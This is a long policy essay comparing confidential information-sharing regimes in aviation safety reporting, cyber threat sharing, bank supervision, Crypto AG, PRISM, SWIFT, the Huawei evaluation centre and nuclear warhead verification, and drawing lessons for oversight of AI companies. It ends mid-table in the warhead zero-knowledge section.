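A pilot, controller or mechanic files a report online or by post. The top part, called the identification strip, carries the person's name and address. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the report is then handled. Two analysts read it within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter with questions. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends a warning without names to whoever can fix it. NASA then returns the strip to the reporter, stamped to show when the report arrived, and keeps no copy. Analysts remove any other details that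 could identify someone, put the most useful reports into a public database and destroy the originals.

Reports of crimes and accidents are the exceptions, and NASA passes them on with the names still attached. It sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, with copies of both to the FAA.

Suppose a captain misreads a chart, descends to the wrong altitude and reports it to NASA. The FAA may not ask for the report or use it against the captain, but it may still open a case if it learns about the descent from someone else. The captain can then produce the stamped strip. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the captain's licence, provided that:

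- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the captain in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the captain sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when the captain should have noticed it.

The reporter holds the proof of filing, so NASA can delete its record of who filed the report and the reporter can still claim the benefit.

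Until 1979, one report to the system protected everybody involved in an incident, and the FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether somebody had filed one. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, wanted to abolish the immunity. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

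Bond was partly right, because a regulator that can't punish careless pilots loses some of its power to deter them. But the immunity did not cause all the lost cases. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% of them had failed because the agency did not, or could not, ask NASA in time. In a sample of about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978, only 175 matched a report. As a compromise, the two sides limited the immunity to the person who filed the report and began requiring that person to prove they had filed it.

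The ban on using the reports is also in federal regulations, which are harder to change than an agency's policy. The waiver of penalties has weaker support because the FAA sets it out in a circular that, by its own terms, does not have the force of law. A future administrator could try to withdraw the waiver, as Bond did, though pilots would probably respond by reporting less.

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports, and it now generally gets over 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It received about 400 a month at the start. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. A breach may have gone unnoticed, but pilots would probably notice the kind they fear most, where the FAA uses a report against a pilot, because the FAA would have to bring a case. A thief could also steal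 few names, because NASA keeps them only for reports it is still processing.

Once NASA destroys the names, it cannot go back to a reporter to check a story, and Bond complained that much of the data was unverified and nearly a year old. This matters less when others can check the hazard themselves. In one early case, two pilots separately reported that controllers near Las Vegas had assigned them an altitude of 3,500 feet in an area where the safe minimum was 4,800. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures without needing to know who the pilots were. The reports are much less useful for measuring how common a mistake is, because some people report more readily than others.

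### Cyber attacks and a law that keeps expiring

A company that hackers have attacked often has information that could protect others, such as the internet addresses the attackers used. Its lawyers may still advise it not to share this information, because customers could sue, journalists could request the information from the government, and a regulator could use it to show that the company's security was poor.

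Congress tried to remove these risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act lets companies voluntarily share information about threats with the government and with each other. A company that follows the Act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal data, is protected from lawsuits over the sharing. According to Inside Privacy, the shared information is also exempt from public-records requests, and sharing it does not waive a company's legal privileges. Regulators may not use the information to justify action against the company's lawful activities, but they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules.

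In aviation, the government had the secrets go to NASA, which had no power to punish the people who provided them. The 2015 Act instead lets the government receive secrets but forbids it to use them for punishment. This is easier than finding another agency like NASA, but it requires more trust from providers, who must rely on a regulator to ignore something it may have read. The regulator can still act if it learns about the same attack from another source.

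Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and on 12 November Congress revived it until the end of January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In February 2026 Congress renewed it until September, retroactive to the original expiry, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry to 11 December, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

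Three days before that deadline, the House introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again (Matishak 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The Trump administration wants a renewal of several years, and banks, utilities and other industries have asked for protection until 2035 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Companies therefore can't be sure that the government's promise will still hold in a few months, because of a dispute that has little to do with how well the government has kept their secrets.

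The Act limits the damage from a lapse by continuing to protect information that companies shared before it expired. But a company deciding whether to share something new in October 2025 could not know that Congress would later protect that information retroactively.

The first lapse seems to have changed little, and Computer Weekly judged its effect on sharing to be limited. Paubox reports that Errol Weiss, security chief of a group through which health organisations share such information, said the lapse had almost no effect on its members. But those members already knew and trusted each other, and the lapse lasted only six weeks. Companies that share mainly with the government may have been more cautious, and a permanent expiry would be a harder test of everyone's sharing habits.

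### Bank examiners and the stolen emails

Banks have no choice about sharing information with their supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the US Treasury that supervises national banks, has long stationed examiners inside the largest ones. Anthropic has compared some of its outside evaluators to these resident examiners. The OCC's examiners can read internal reports and loan files and question managers. The OCC can also fine a bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its executives.

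Several laws protect what the examiners learn. Their reports and ratings belong to the agency, and a bank may not publish even its own rating. Public-records law exempts examination reports from disclosure. A bank that shows an examiner its lawyers' advice can still withhold that advice from people who sue it. An examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers without permission can go to prison for up to a year.

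This secrecy makes it easier for a regulator to be strict. A regulator that had to publish its criticisms might hesitate to make them, because depositors who learned of a poor rating might withdraw their money and cause the failure that the examiners were trying to prevent. But secrecy also hides weak supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve examiners that its depositors had never seen.

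These laws could not stop intruders from reading the email of more than 100 OCC accounts for over a year before Microsoft alerted the agency in February 2025. S&P Global dates the start of the breach to May 2023, while Finextra dates it to June and says the hackers gained access to more than 150,000 emails. The messages included sensitive information about banks' financial condition. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*, the messages may also have contained assessments of banks' security weaknesses and the contents of National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for records in terrorism and espionage cases.

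Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reported in April that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Banking Dive reported that Bank of America also paused, but Citi did not because it had not been sending classified information by email. The banks feared that the breach at the OCC could put their own computer networks at risk.

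The banks still had to let the examiners in, so their protest could change only how they shared information. This sanction is modest but useful, because an examiner can read a document at the bank and leave it there, as nuclear inspectors do with some design plans. This takes longer, and the examiner's notes still need protection, but someone who hacked the regulator's email would no longer find the document itself. Citi's habits suggest that a large bank could satisfy its regulator without emailing its most sensitive papers, and the OCC could have required this of every bank before the breach.

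### The chemical-plant database

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress worried that terrorists would steal dangerous chemicals from American plants or blow up a plant near a city. Under a programme that began in 2007, companies with such plants had to give the government surveys of what they stored, assessments of how an attacker might exploit their weak points, and plans for guarding their sites. They also had to submit staff details for checks against terrorist watch lists. The government could fine plants that did not comply.

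The information went into an online tool run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also receives much of what companies share under the 2015 Act. Hackers broke into the tool on 23 January 2024 and had access until 26 January. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* says they used a flaw in software made by Ivanti. Four days before the break-in, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's products.

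CISA's investigation found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data. But CISA (2024) warned companies in a letter of 20 June 2024 that the hackers might have seen the surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans and staff submissions. Journalists had reported the breach in March, and TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* describes the June notice as the agency's first official disclosure. A plant warned in January that someone might have read its security plan could have moved guards and changed locks, but by June a competent attacker would have had almost five months to use the plan.

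Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, six months before the break-in, so the government could no longer demand most of this information, but CISA still had the files. While the programme was running, the agency needed the plans so that its inspectors could check whether plants were following them. Once inspections had stopped, keeping the plans online brought little benefit and left the plants exposed to theft. CISA may have expected Congress to revive the programme within weeks. A rule requiring it to delete the files or move them offline after an expiry would have discouraged it from waiting.

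### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Microsoft has the opposite problem, because it shares its own secrets with many other companies. It normally publishes fixes for its software once a month. Attackers study each fix to work out what was wrong, then attack customers who have not installed it. Microsoft therefore tells selected security firms about the flaws in advance, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, so that their products can block attacks as soon as the fixes appear. The firms sign non-disclosure agreements and may not sell tools for breaking into networks.

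In March 2012 someone published code for attacking a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed. Microsoft (2012) acknowledged that the code appeared to match what it had given its partners. The researcher who found the flaw had reported it through another company, which denied leaking it, and the code contained markers that Microsoft's own security team used, according to SecurityWeek. Investigators could tell from the markers which channel to examine. In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that Microsoft had expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its agreement.

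The second suspected leak is harder to prove. In May 2025, at a hacking contest in Berlin, a researcher demonstrated a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Attackers began trying to exploit it on 7 July, hours after some of Microsoft's partners received details, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Microsoft blamed groups based in China for the widespread attacks that followed. Windows Central lists the NNSA, Anthropic's partner in testing for nuclear risks, among the targets.

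The timing is suspicious, but the public evidence does not prove a leak. Skilled attackers could have found the flaw themselves, especially once the contest had shown that SharePoint had one. Microsoft investigated its partners but did not publicly identify a culprit. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) reports that Microsoft announced limits on Chinese companies' access on 20 August. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that firms in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government would get only written descriptions, not sample attack code.

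This rule is sensible even if nobody leaked, because it is more useful here to ask what a recipient may have to disclose than whether it is honest. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the government within 48 hours. A Chinese security firm could sincerely promise Microsoft to keep a secret and then find that Chinese law did not allow it to.

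Microsoft now requires applicants to declare any duty to report flaws to others. It gives firms with such a duty general information six hours before the monthly fixes, while its more experienced partners get five days. The shorter warning reduces the time in which a leak would help an attacker by 95%, but it also leaves the restricted firms little time to protect their own customers, many of whom use Microsoft's products too. The clearinghouse for software flaws that the US government created in 2026 will also have to choose between warning defenders early and keeping the number of recipients small.

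### Who can punish, and who keeps the secret

| Recipient | Can it punish the provider? | What does it keep? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, for aviation reports | No | Reports without names |
| Government, under the 2015 Act | The Act forbids regulators to use the information for this | Technical details of attacks |
| OCC | Yes | Examination records and correspondence |
| CISA, for chemical plants | Yes, until July 2023 | Full security plans |
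| Microsoft's security partners | No | Details of flaws, which lose most of their value after customers install a fix |

A recipient's power to punish the provider mainly affects what information it receives. The OCC can order a bank to produce a document, but it can't easily order a manager to admit to a mistake that nobody wrote down. Pilots regularly make such admissions to NASA. In 1979 about 70% of the reports in its database revealed human error, and a NASA official told Congress that people often described mistakes they had told nobody else about. A law could require an AI company to hand over its test results, since they are more like the bank's documents. But a regulator that can impose large fines might never hear about an engineer's suspicion that somebody ran a test badly, which is more like a pilot's mistake.

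The risk of theft depends more on how a recipient stores secrets than on whether it can punish anyone. A recipient with no power to punish may still lose secrets, as Microsoft's partner did in 2012, and an honest regulator may keep years of sensitive email within a hacker's reach. NASA's clean record fits the view that discarding secrets protects them. But it is only one case, and foreign spies would try much harder to get an unreleased AI model than to learn which pilot flew at the wrong altitude.

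NASA's method would also be harder to use with AI companies because there are so few of them. An anonymous report of a missed runway could come from any of thousands of pilots. If only five companies can train a certain kind of model, a random guess at which one had an accident has a one in five chance of being right, and a few technical details may be enough to identify the company. The aviation organisations faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s, when they asked for airlines and aircraft types to be left out.

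A body that judges whether a model is safe may also need to re-examine the evidence if somebody disputes its findings, so it can't destroy everything as NASA does. It could leave the sealed evidence with the company and keep only a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. The company could still refuse to unseal the evidence, so this would work only if someone other than the body that receives confessions could penalize it for refusing.

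## Private firms that worked with intelligence agencies

A firm that works with an intelligence agency often puts at risk the secrets of its customers, who may not know about the work, whereas a chemical plant that gives its security plan to a regulator mostly risks its own secrets. If the customers find out, they can take their business elsewhere, and their governments can sue or ban the firm. These relationships have ranged from complete deception to open inspection, and some survived publicity much better than others.

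### Crypto AG and its hidden owners

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. More than 120 governments bought from it, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. They didn't know that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, owned the company.

The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints Greg Miller's 2020 *Washington Post* investigation of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The investigation drew on internal histories by the CIA and the BND, West Germany's intelligence agency. In 1951 the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed over dinner to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1970 the two agencies bought the company for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein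 law firm hid the purchase behind shell companies.

Crypto's cipher machines mixed each message with a stream of characters that looked random. If the stream repeats, codebreakers can use the pattern to recover the message. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States, designed the internal workings of Crypto's first all-electronic model, launched in 1967. Streams from rigged machines seemed never to repeat, but they did so often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern, sometimes cutting months of codebreaking to seconds. Friendly governments got a secure version. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto's machines.

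After the purchase, only one member of Crypto's board knew about the CIA's role. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, says that the company's own employees did not know who owned it. This put them in danger. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, who did not know the machines were rigged, and held him for nine months. Crypto paid about $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied, for his release and then dismissed him. Bühler and former colleagues told reporters about their suspicions, and several governments suspended or cancelled their contracts. According to the CIA's history, Iran started buying again almost immediately.

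The BND decided the risk of exposure was too great and sold its share. Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The operation probably survived the earlier reports because they gave customers reason to be suspicious but no proof. Few governments had mathematicians who could find the flaw themselves, and a government that left Crypto would have had to trust another foreign supplier.

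The CIA had sold the business by the time the full story came out in 2020, so others bore the consequences. Switzerland revoked the export licence of Crypto International, which had bought the brand and the foreign business. The company's chairman said he had known nothing about the CIA's involvement. Later that year the company announced it would dismiss most of its staff.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 who was behind Crypto and had benefited from it, but that the government learned of this only in late 2019, SecurityWeek reported. The inquiry committee, GPDel (2020), criticised the service for playing the case down even then. According to Swissinfo, it also blamed the government's weak supervision. Swiss neutrality had helped Crypto sell its machines, so foreign customers now had reason to doubt other Swiss security firms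 too.

### The companies named in the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. PRISM, the best-known programme in them, collected messages from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other American internet companies. It operated under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the NSA to target foreigners outside the United States. A secret court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets. The government gives a company a list of identifiers, such as email addresses, and the company must hand over the matching messages without telling the users.

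A few lawyers and executives at each company knew about the orders but could not legally explain what the company had done. Yahoo challenged an earlier version of the surveillance law in 2008 and lost. The government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public did not learn how hard Yahoo had resisted until 2014. Before then, foreign customers could not tell whether a company had fought in court or cooperated voluntarily.

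The companies did not know about some of the collection. In October 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were tapping private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. The US government was therefore secretly taking data from companies that it could already compel to cooperate.

The companies responded partly with encryption. Google and others encrypted the traffic between their data centres, and in 2014 Apple changed the iPhone so that it could no longer unlock customers' devices. Encryption that a company could not undo was the firmest reassurance it could offer, because a court could not then force it to hand over readable data. This doesn't work for every service, since a company usually needs to read its customers' data to process it.

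Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn went to court for permission to disclose more about the national security orders they received. A settlement in January 2014 let them publish the number of orders, but only in broad ranges such as 0 to 999. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact figures and finally lost in 2024. In 2017 Microsoft dropped a lawsuit over orders that kept it from notifying customers, after the Justice Department agreed to use such orders more sparingly.

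DevX reported that two secure email services closed. One of them, Lavabit, shut down after a court ordered its owner to hand over the keys that protected every customer's traffic.

#### How much business they lost

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2013 that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years because of the news about NSA spying. VentureBeat's *If NSA spying costs U.S. cloud companies $35B, where will that money* reports that ITIF called the figures a rough guess. The lower figure assumes that the companies would eventually lose 10% of the foreign market, and the higher assumes 20%. ITIF relied on a survey taken within weeks of the first news, in which 56% of respondents outside the United States said they were less likely to use an American provider. Their answers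 didn't commit them to switching, and moving a company's data is expensive. CBS News' *NSA snooping could cost tech companies big bucks* quotes ITIF's warning that the data were "still thin".

*The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, by the research firm Forrester, put the loss at up to $180 billion, or a quarter of the industry's revenue. Forrester reached this figure partly by assuming that American customers would also avoid American providers for their overseas business. It also counted losses at foreign providers whose own governments spied, so the total covers more than American firms' losses. Lemos (2013), in *NSA Snooping Likely to Damage U.S. Cloud Services Industry*, described both Forrester's and ITIF's forecasts as worst cases.

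Forrester's later study, *PRISM's Business Impact*, cut the firm's estimate to $47 billion over three years and found that fewer than a third of companies outside the United States had moved their data. It called the earlier fears overblown, although $47 billion is more than ITIF's highest figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Forrester included outsourcing as well as cloud services. In 2015 ITIF said losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion (Fortune, 2015), but it gave no new total. ITIF was urging Congress to limit surveillance, which gave it a reason to stress the damage.

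No estimate of the sales lost because of the disclosures is reliable, since nobody can observe how much the companies would have sold without them. American firms later increased their share of the European cloud market. The legal damage is easier to see. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance law. The rulings left thousands of companies unsure whether their transfers were legal.

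### SWIFT and the overseers who can stop a search

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over messages stored in the United States. SWIFT could not simply refuse, but it negotiated limits. The Treasury could search the data only for terrorism investigations, an outside firm audited the searches, and SWIFT's own representatives could watch them and stop any that broke the rules.

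*The New York Times* revealed the programme in June 2006. Bank customers had known nothing about it, and Belgium's privacy regulator found that SWIFT had broken data protection law, though it cleared the company two years later. SWIFT had stored identical copies of its messages in Europe and the United States, but from January 2010 it kept European messages in Europe. The Treasury could no longer get them with an order to SWIFT's American office, so it needed an agreement with the EU. The European Parliament rejected the first version and accepted a revised one in July 2010.

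#### How a request works

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021 and describes how the system works in practice. About once a month, Treasury staff draft a request for particular types of message from particular regions. They must keep the request as narrow as possible and explain the terrorist threat behind it. Requests averaged 136 pages.

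The Treasury sends a copy of the request to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol's staff check whether the request meets the agreement's conditions and consult the agency's data protection officer, usually within two days. SWIFT may release the data only after Europol approves, and Europol never sees the messages.

SWIFT then delivers the messages in bulk to a Treasury database that is not connected to any other. A search will not run until the analyst enters the reason for linking the target to terrorism. Overseers can follow the search as it happens. SWIFT appoints three of them full time, and the European Commission appoints another. They can demand more information or block the search, and the Treasury may not pass on any results until they have finished their review.

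Police can use the results as leads but not as evidence in court. The Treasury must delete messages within five years of receiving them unless someone has extracted them.

#### What the reviews found

In those three years the overseers checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad. That is about one search blocked in 260, which could mean that analysts had learned the rules or that the overseers were lenient. Either way, the overseers had real power to block searches, and they also used it on requests from European authorities. The Treasury said that 44 of 508 such requests lacked a sufficient link to terrorism.

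Europol's check looks weaker. It approved all 33 requests from the Treasury without asking for more information. In 2011 its data protection supervisors found that it was approving requests too vague to verify, partly based on oral briefings. The paperwork has improved since then, but Europol has an interest in approving requests because it receives almost half of the leads from all searches. The Commission warned that Europol should keep its cooperation with the Americans separate from its checks on them.

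The reviewers examined 20 searches and found no violations. They also learned that the Treasury had accidentally kept some raw data for more than five years. Treasury staff discovered this in September 2020 and reported it to SWIFT's auditors, who watched them delete the data a week later. Analysts had not been able to search it. A more lasting problem is that any message an analyst opens, even for a few seconds, counts as extracted, and the reviewers got no assurance that the Treasury would ever delete such messages.

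The reviewers had to sign non-disclosure agreements with criminal penalties, and the Treasury read their report before publication to remove secrets. The reviewers wrote that these restrictions did not hamper them, but the public has to take that on trust. The Treasury also will not publish how many messages it receives, because it believes terrorists could use the figure to avoid detection.

Some of the documents Snowden disclosed in 2013 suggested that the NSA was also getting into SWIFT's network directly, and the European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension. The Commission asked for an explanation and accepted written American assurances that no part of the US government had collected messages from SWIFT in the EU outside the agreement. The Treasury repeated these assurances in the 2022 review. The overseers cannot verify them, because they see only the Treasury's searches.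 The assurances also don't cover firms outside the EU that connect banks to SWIFT. Files that hackers published in 2017 appeared to show that the NSA had broken into one such firm in Dubai, though the firm denied it.

### The Huawei evaluation centre

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, supplied much of the hardware in Britain's phone and broadband networks. British officials worried that China could use this hardware to spy or to shut the networks down. In 2010 Huawei agreed to open a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where inspectors could study its products. Huawei paid for the centre, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*.

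According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, about 40 people at the centre examined Huawei's equipment and source code. They worked for a Huawei company but needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chose which products they examined.

From 2014 a board supervised the centre. Its chair was a senior GCHQ official, in later years the head of the NCSC, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. Board members could not disclose what they learned without written consent from the information's owner, unless a court or the law required it. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. In 2020 they found mostly small lapses, such as the late delivery of six of the nine pieces of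 hardware the centre had requested.

The arrangement gave an agency that also breaks into foreign networks access to Huawei's secrets. Any flaw the inspectors found could have helped GCHQ attack Huawei's customers elsewhere. There is no public evidence that GCHQ used the centre this way, and Huawei was able to fix the flaws the centre reported to it.

#### What the inspectors found

In its 2016 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. Two years later it gave "only limited assurance" of this. The South China Morning Post reported that in 2019 the board blamed flaws in Huawei's products on poor "basic engineering competence and cybersecurity hygiene", which meant that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. The board did not attribute the flaws to the Chinese state. According to Converge Digest, the 2020 report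 described a flaw of "national significance". By 2021 Huawei had fixed every flaw that the centre reported the previous year, but the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of the company's software.

The inspectors also had trouble confirming that the source code they were shown matched the software on the network. A phone company installs finished software, which a computer generates from source code. If the inspectors can't reproduce that software from the code they have, the network may be running something else. They had struggled with this for years before Huawei supplied eight product versions in 2020 that they could reproduce. Anyone who tests an AI model before release has a similar problem, because the company may change the model afterwards.

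#### Why inspection did not settle the argument

The centre could tell ministers how well Huawei wrote its software, but much of the political argument was about what China might do later. Huawei could release a harmful update after an inspection, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work. A careless mistake can also look exactly like a deliberate back door. American officials wanted Britain to exclude the company altogether, and Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) found that the board's technical detail strengthened their case, even though the board did not accuse China of causing the flaws.

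In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei keep a limited role in the country's telecoms networks. That May the United States tightened its sanctions to stop Huawei from getting chips made with American technology. The NCSC feared that it could no longer vouch for Huawei products with replacement parts, and in July ministers banned the purchase of new Huawei equipment for 5G mobile networks and ordered phone companies to remove existing equipment from those networks by the end of 2027. American pressure and a revolt among the government's own MPs probably also influenced the decision. The sanctions disrupted Huawei's evaluation centre too, and Huawei had to transfer it to a separate company to keep it running.

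Huawei's openness helped it sell in Britain for a decade but also gave its opponents an official list of its defects. Its main rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, faced no comparable public inspection, so nobody could say whether their software was much better. If only one company agrees to inspection, it can look worse than competitors that refuse. Governments can avoid this by inspecting all the companies.

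### What helps a relationship survive exposure

| Relationship | Who knew at first | Who could check | What publicity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Both agencies and a few insiders | No customer | Some contracts in the 1990s, then the successor's export licence |
| Internet companies under US orders | Officials, judges and a few company staff | A secret court and Congress | Some foreign business and two EU data agreements |
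| SWIFT | The Treasury, SWIFT and some central banks | Auditors and SWIFT's overseers, joined later by an EU overseer | A legal dispute and stricter terms |
| Huawei centre | The public | The NCSC and auditors | Published defects that opponents could cite |

SWIFT's arrangement with the Treasury survived disclosure best, largely because SWIFT had insisted on limits while the programme was still secret. When newspapers revealed it, European negotiators could build on existing audits and overseers. Crypto AG's owners had no comparable safeguards to offer, because their operation depended on deceiving customers. Before agreeing to work with an agency, a firm can ask whether the arrangement would still work if its customers read the terms. The SWIFT programme could continue in public because most people who send money abroad, including some terrorists, still need a bank.

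Europeans also benefited from the programme. European Sources Online reports that it gave them 70,991 leads between 2016 and 2018, up from 8,998 in the previous review period. Without such benefits, the European Parliament might have ended the agreement after 2013. But a partner that depends on the leads may become less willing to complain.

The survival of these firms doesn't prove that their customers were satisfied, because banks had no practical alternative to SWIFT and few companies could match the American cloud providers. A foreign customer of an AI company can often switch to a rival or run a freely available model on its own computers. An AI company would therefore probably lose more business over a hidden arrangement with an intelligence agency than the cloud providers lost over PRISM.

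Even a well-supervised arrangement depends on who is in power. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that the EU be able to end police data deals with other countries after a "radical change of regime", according to Euronews' *The Hague wants EU police data deals to end after ‘regime change’* (2026). The EU can already withdraw from the SWIFT agreement, which would stop new deliveries. But the Treasury would still hold up to five years of messages, and the overseers work inside its building.

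## Techniques that let a checker learn less

SWIFT's overseers can block a search, but the US Treasury still holds the messages, so Europeans depend on its continued good behaviour. A provider is safer if the checker gets only the answer to an agreed question, not the secret behind it. But both sides then have to trust the equipment that produces the answer. Nuclear scientists have worked on that problem since the late 1980s, and AI testers have recently taken up similar methods.

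### Measuring a warhead without showing the measurement

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their warheads, and inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead and not a dummy. Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays, so a radiation detector could help them check, but a full reading would also help them work out the warhead's design. An information barrier takes the reading and shows them only whether the object passed.

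In one version, the two sides agree on a property that every warhead should have. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a device that checks whether plutonium contains enough of the isotope plutonium-239 to count as weapons grade. Norway and the United Kingdom tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay, in Scotland, in 2012. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a cheat who knows the threshold for such a test also knows exactly what will pass. A lump of suitable plutonium would pass even without a warhead around it.

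A checker can instead compare each object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, by Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, describes such a device from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. The device subtracts background radiation from its reading and sorts the remaining gamma rays into 17 energy ranges. The 17 counts for the accepted warhead become the template. The device then calculates how far each later object's counts differ from the template, allowing for random variation, and reports a match if the difference is small enough.

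Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, use a simple formula for the difference:

χ² = the sum, over all energy ranges, of (M − T)² / T

M is the object's count in a range and T is the template's. Suppose there are only two ranges, with template counts of 400 and 100. A genuine warhead might give 410 and 95, so χ² is 100/400 + 25/100, or 0.5. For a dummy that gives 340 and 160, χ² is 3,600/400 + 3,600/100, or 45. If the limit is 5, the warhead passes and the dummy fails, and the inspectors see none of the counts.

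The Sandia device has two computers, one for the secret counts and one for the operator's keypad and screen. A steel plate separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once a measurement has begun, the computer that handles the counts can send only code numbers for preset messages, so a single fault should not release the counts.

### Why neither side trusts the device

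The country that owns the warhead (the host) worries that the inspection device will reveal too much, while the inspectors worry that it will pass anything the host presents. Seager and colleagues give priority to protecting the warhead's design, so in their scheme the host supplies the device, which gives the inspectors more reason to worry.

Inspectors can check the device in two ways. They can scan the welds on its steel case, because the metal crystals in each weld form a unique pattern and a hole would show up. They can also type in a number, which the device combines with its software to produce a short code. An identical device with software known to be good must produce the same code when given the same number. These checks would expose a crude substitution, but a chip with a hidden switch might return the right code and then be used to cheat.

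Kütt and Glaser found that, after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a system that a host would allow near a real warhead and that inspectors would also trust. They built their own around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped its complete circuit. The processor was designed in the 1970s, so its designers are very unlikely to have planned a back door for warhead inspections. The machine detected subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes. But they had to make new circuit boards to connect it to a detector, and inspectors would need to check those too.

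Even a trustworthy device may not be enough if inspectors know too little about where they use it. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, Norwegians played the inspectors. Security rules kept the British hosts from explaining how the warhead container was built, so the Norwegians could not judge whether someone might fool a detector placed beside it.

### A measurement that contains no secret

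A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented these proofs for mathematical claims, and *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) adapted the idea to physical objects. The paper's method never records the secret, unlike an information barrier, which measures it and then hides it.

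The host fires a beam of neutrons through the object at a set of detectors, and the inspectors check with their own instrument that the beam is as strong as agreed. Before the inspectors arrive, the host secretly adds counts to each detector so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same agreed total. The following numbers are illustrative and use an agreed total of 1,000.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
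|---|---|---|
| Host's secret starting count | 700 | 300 |
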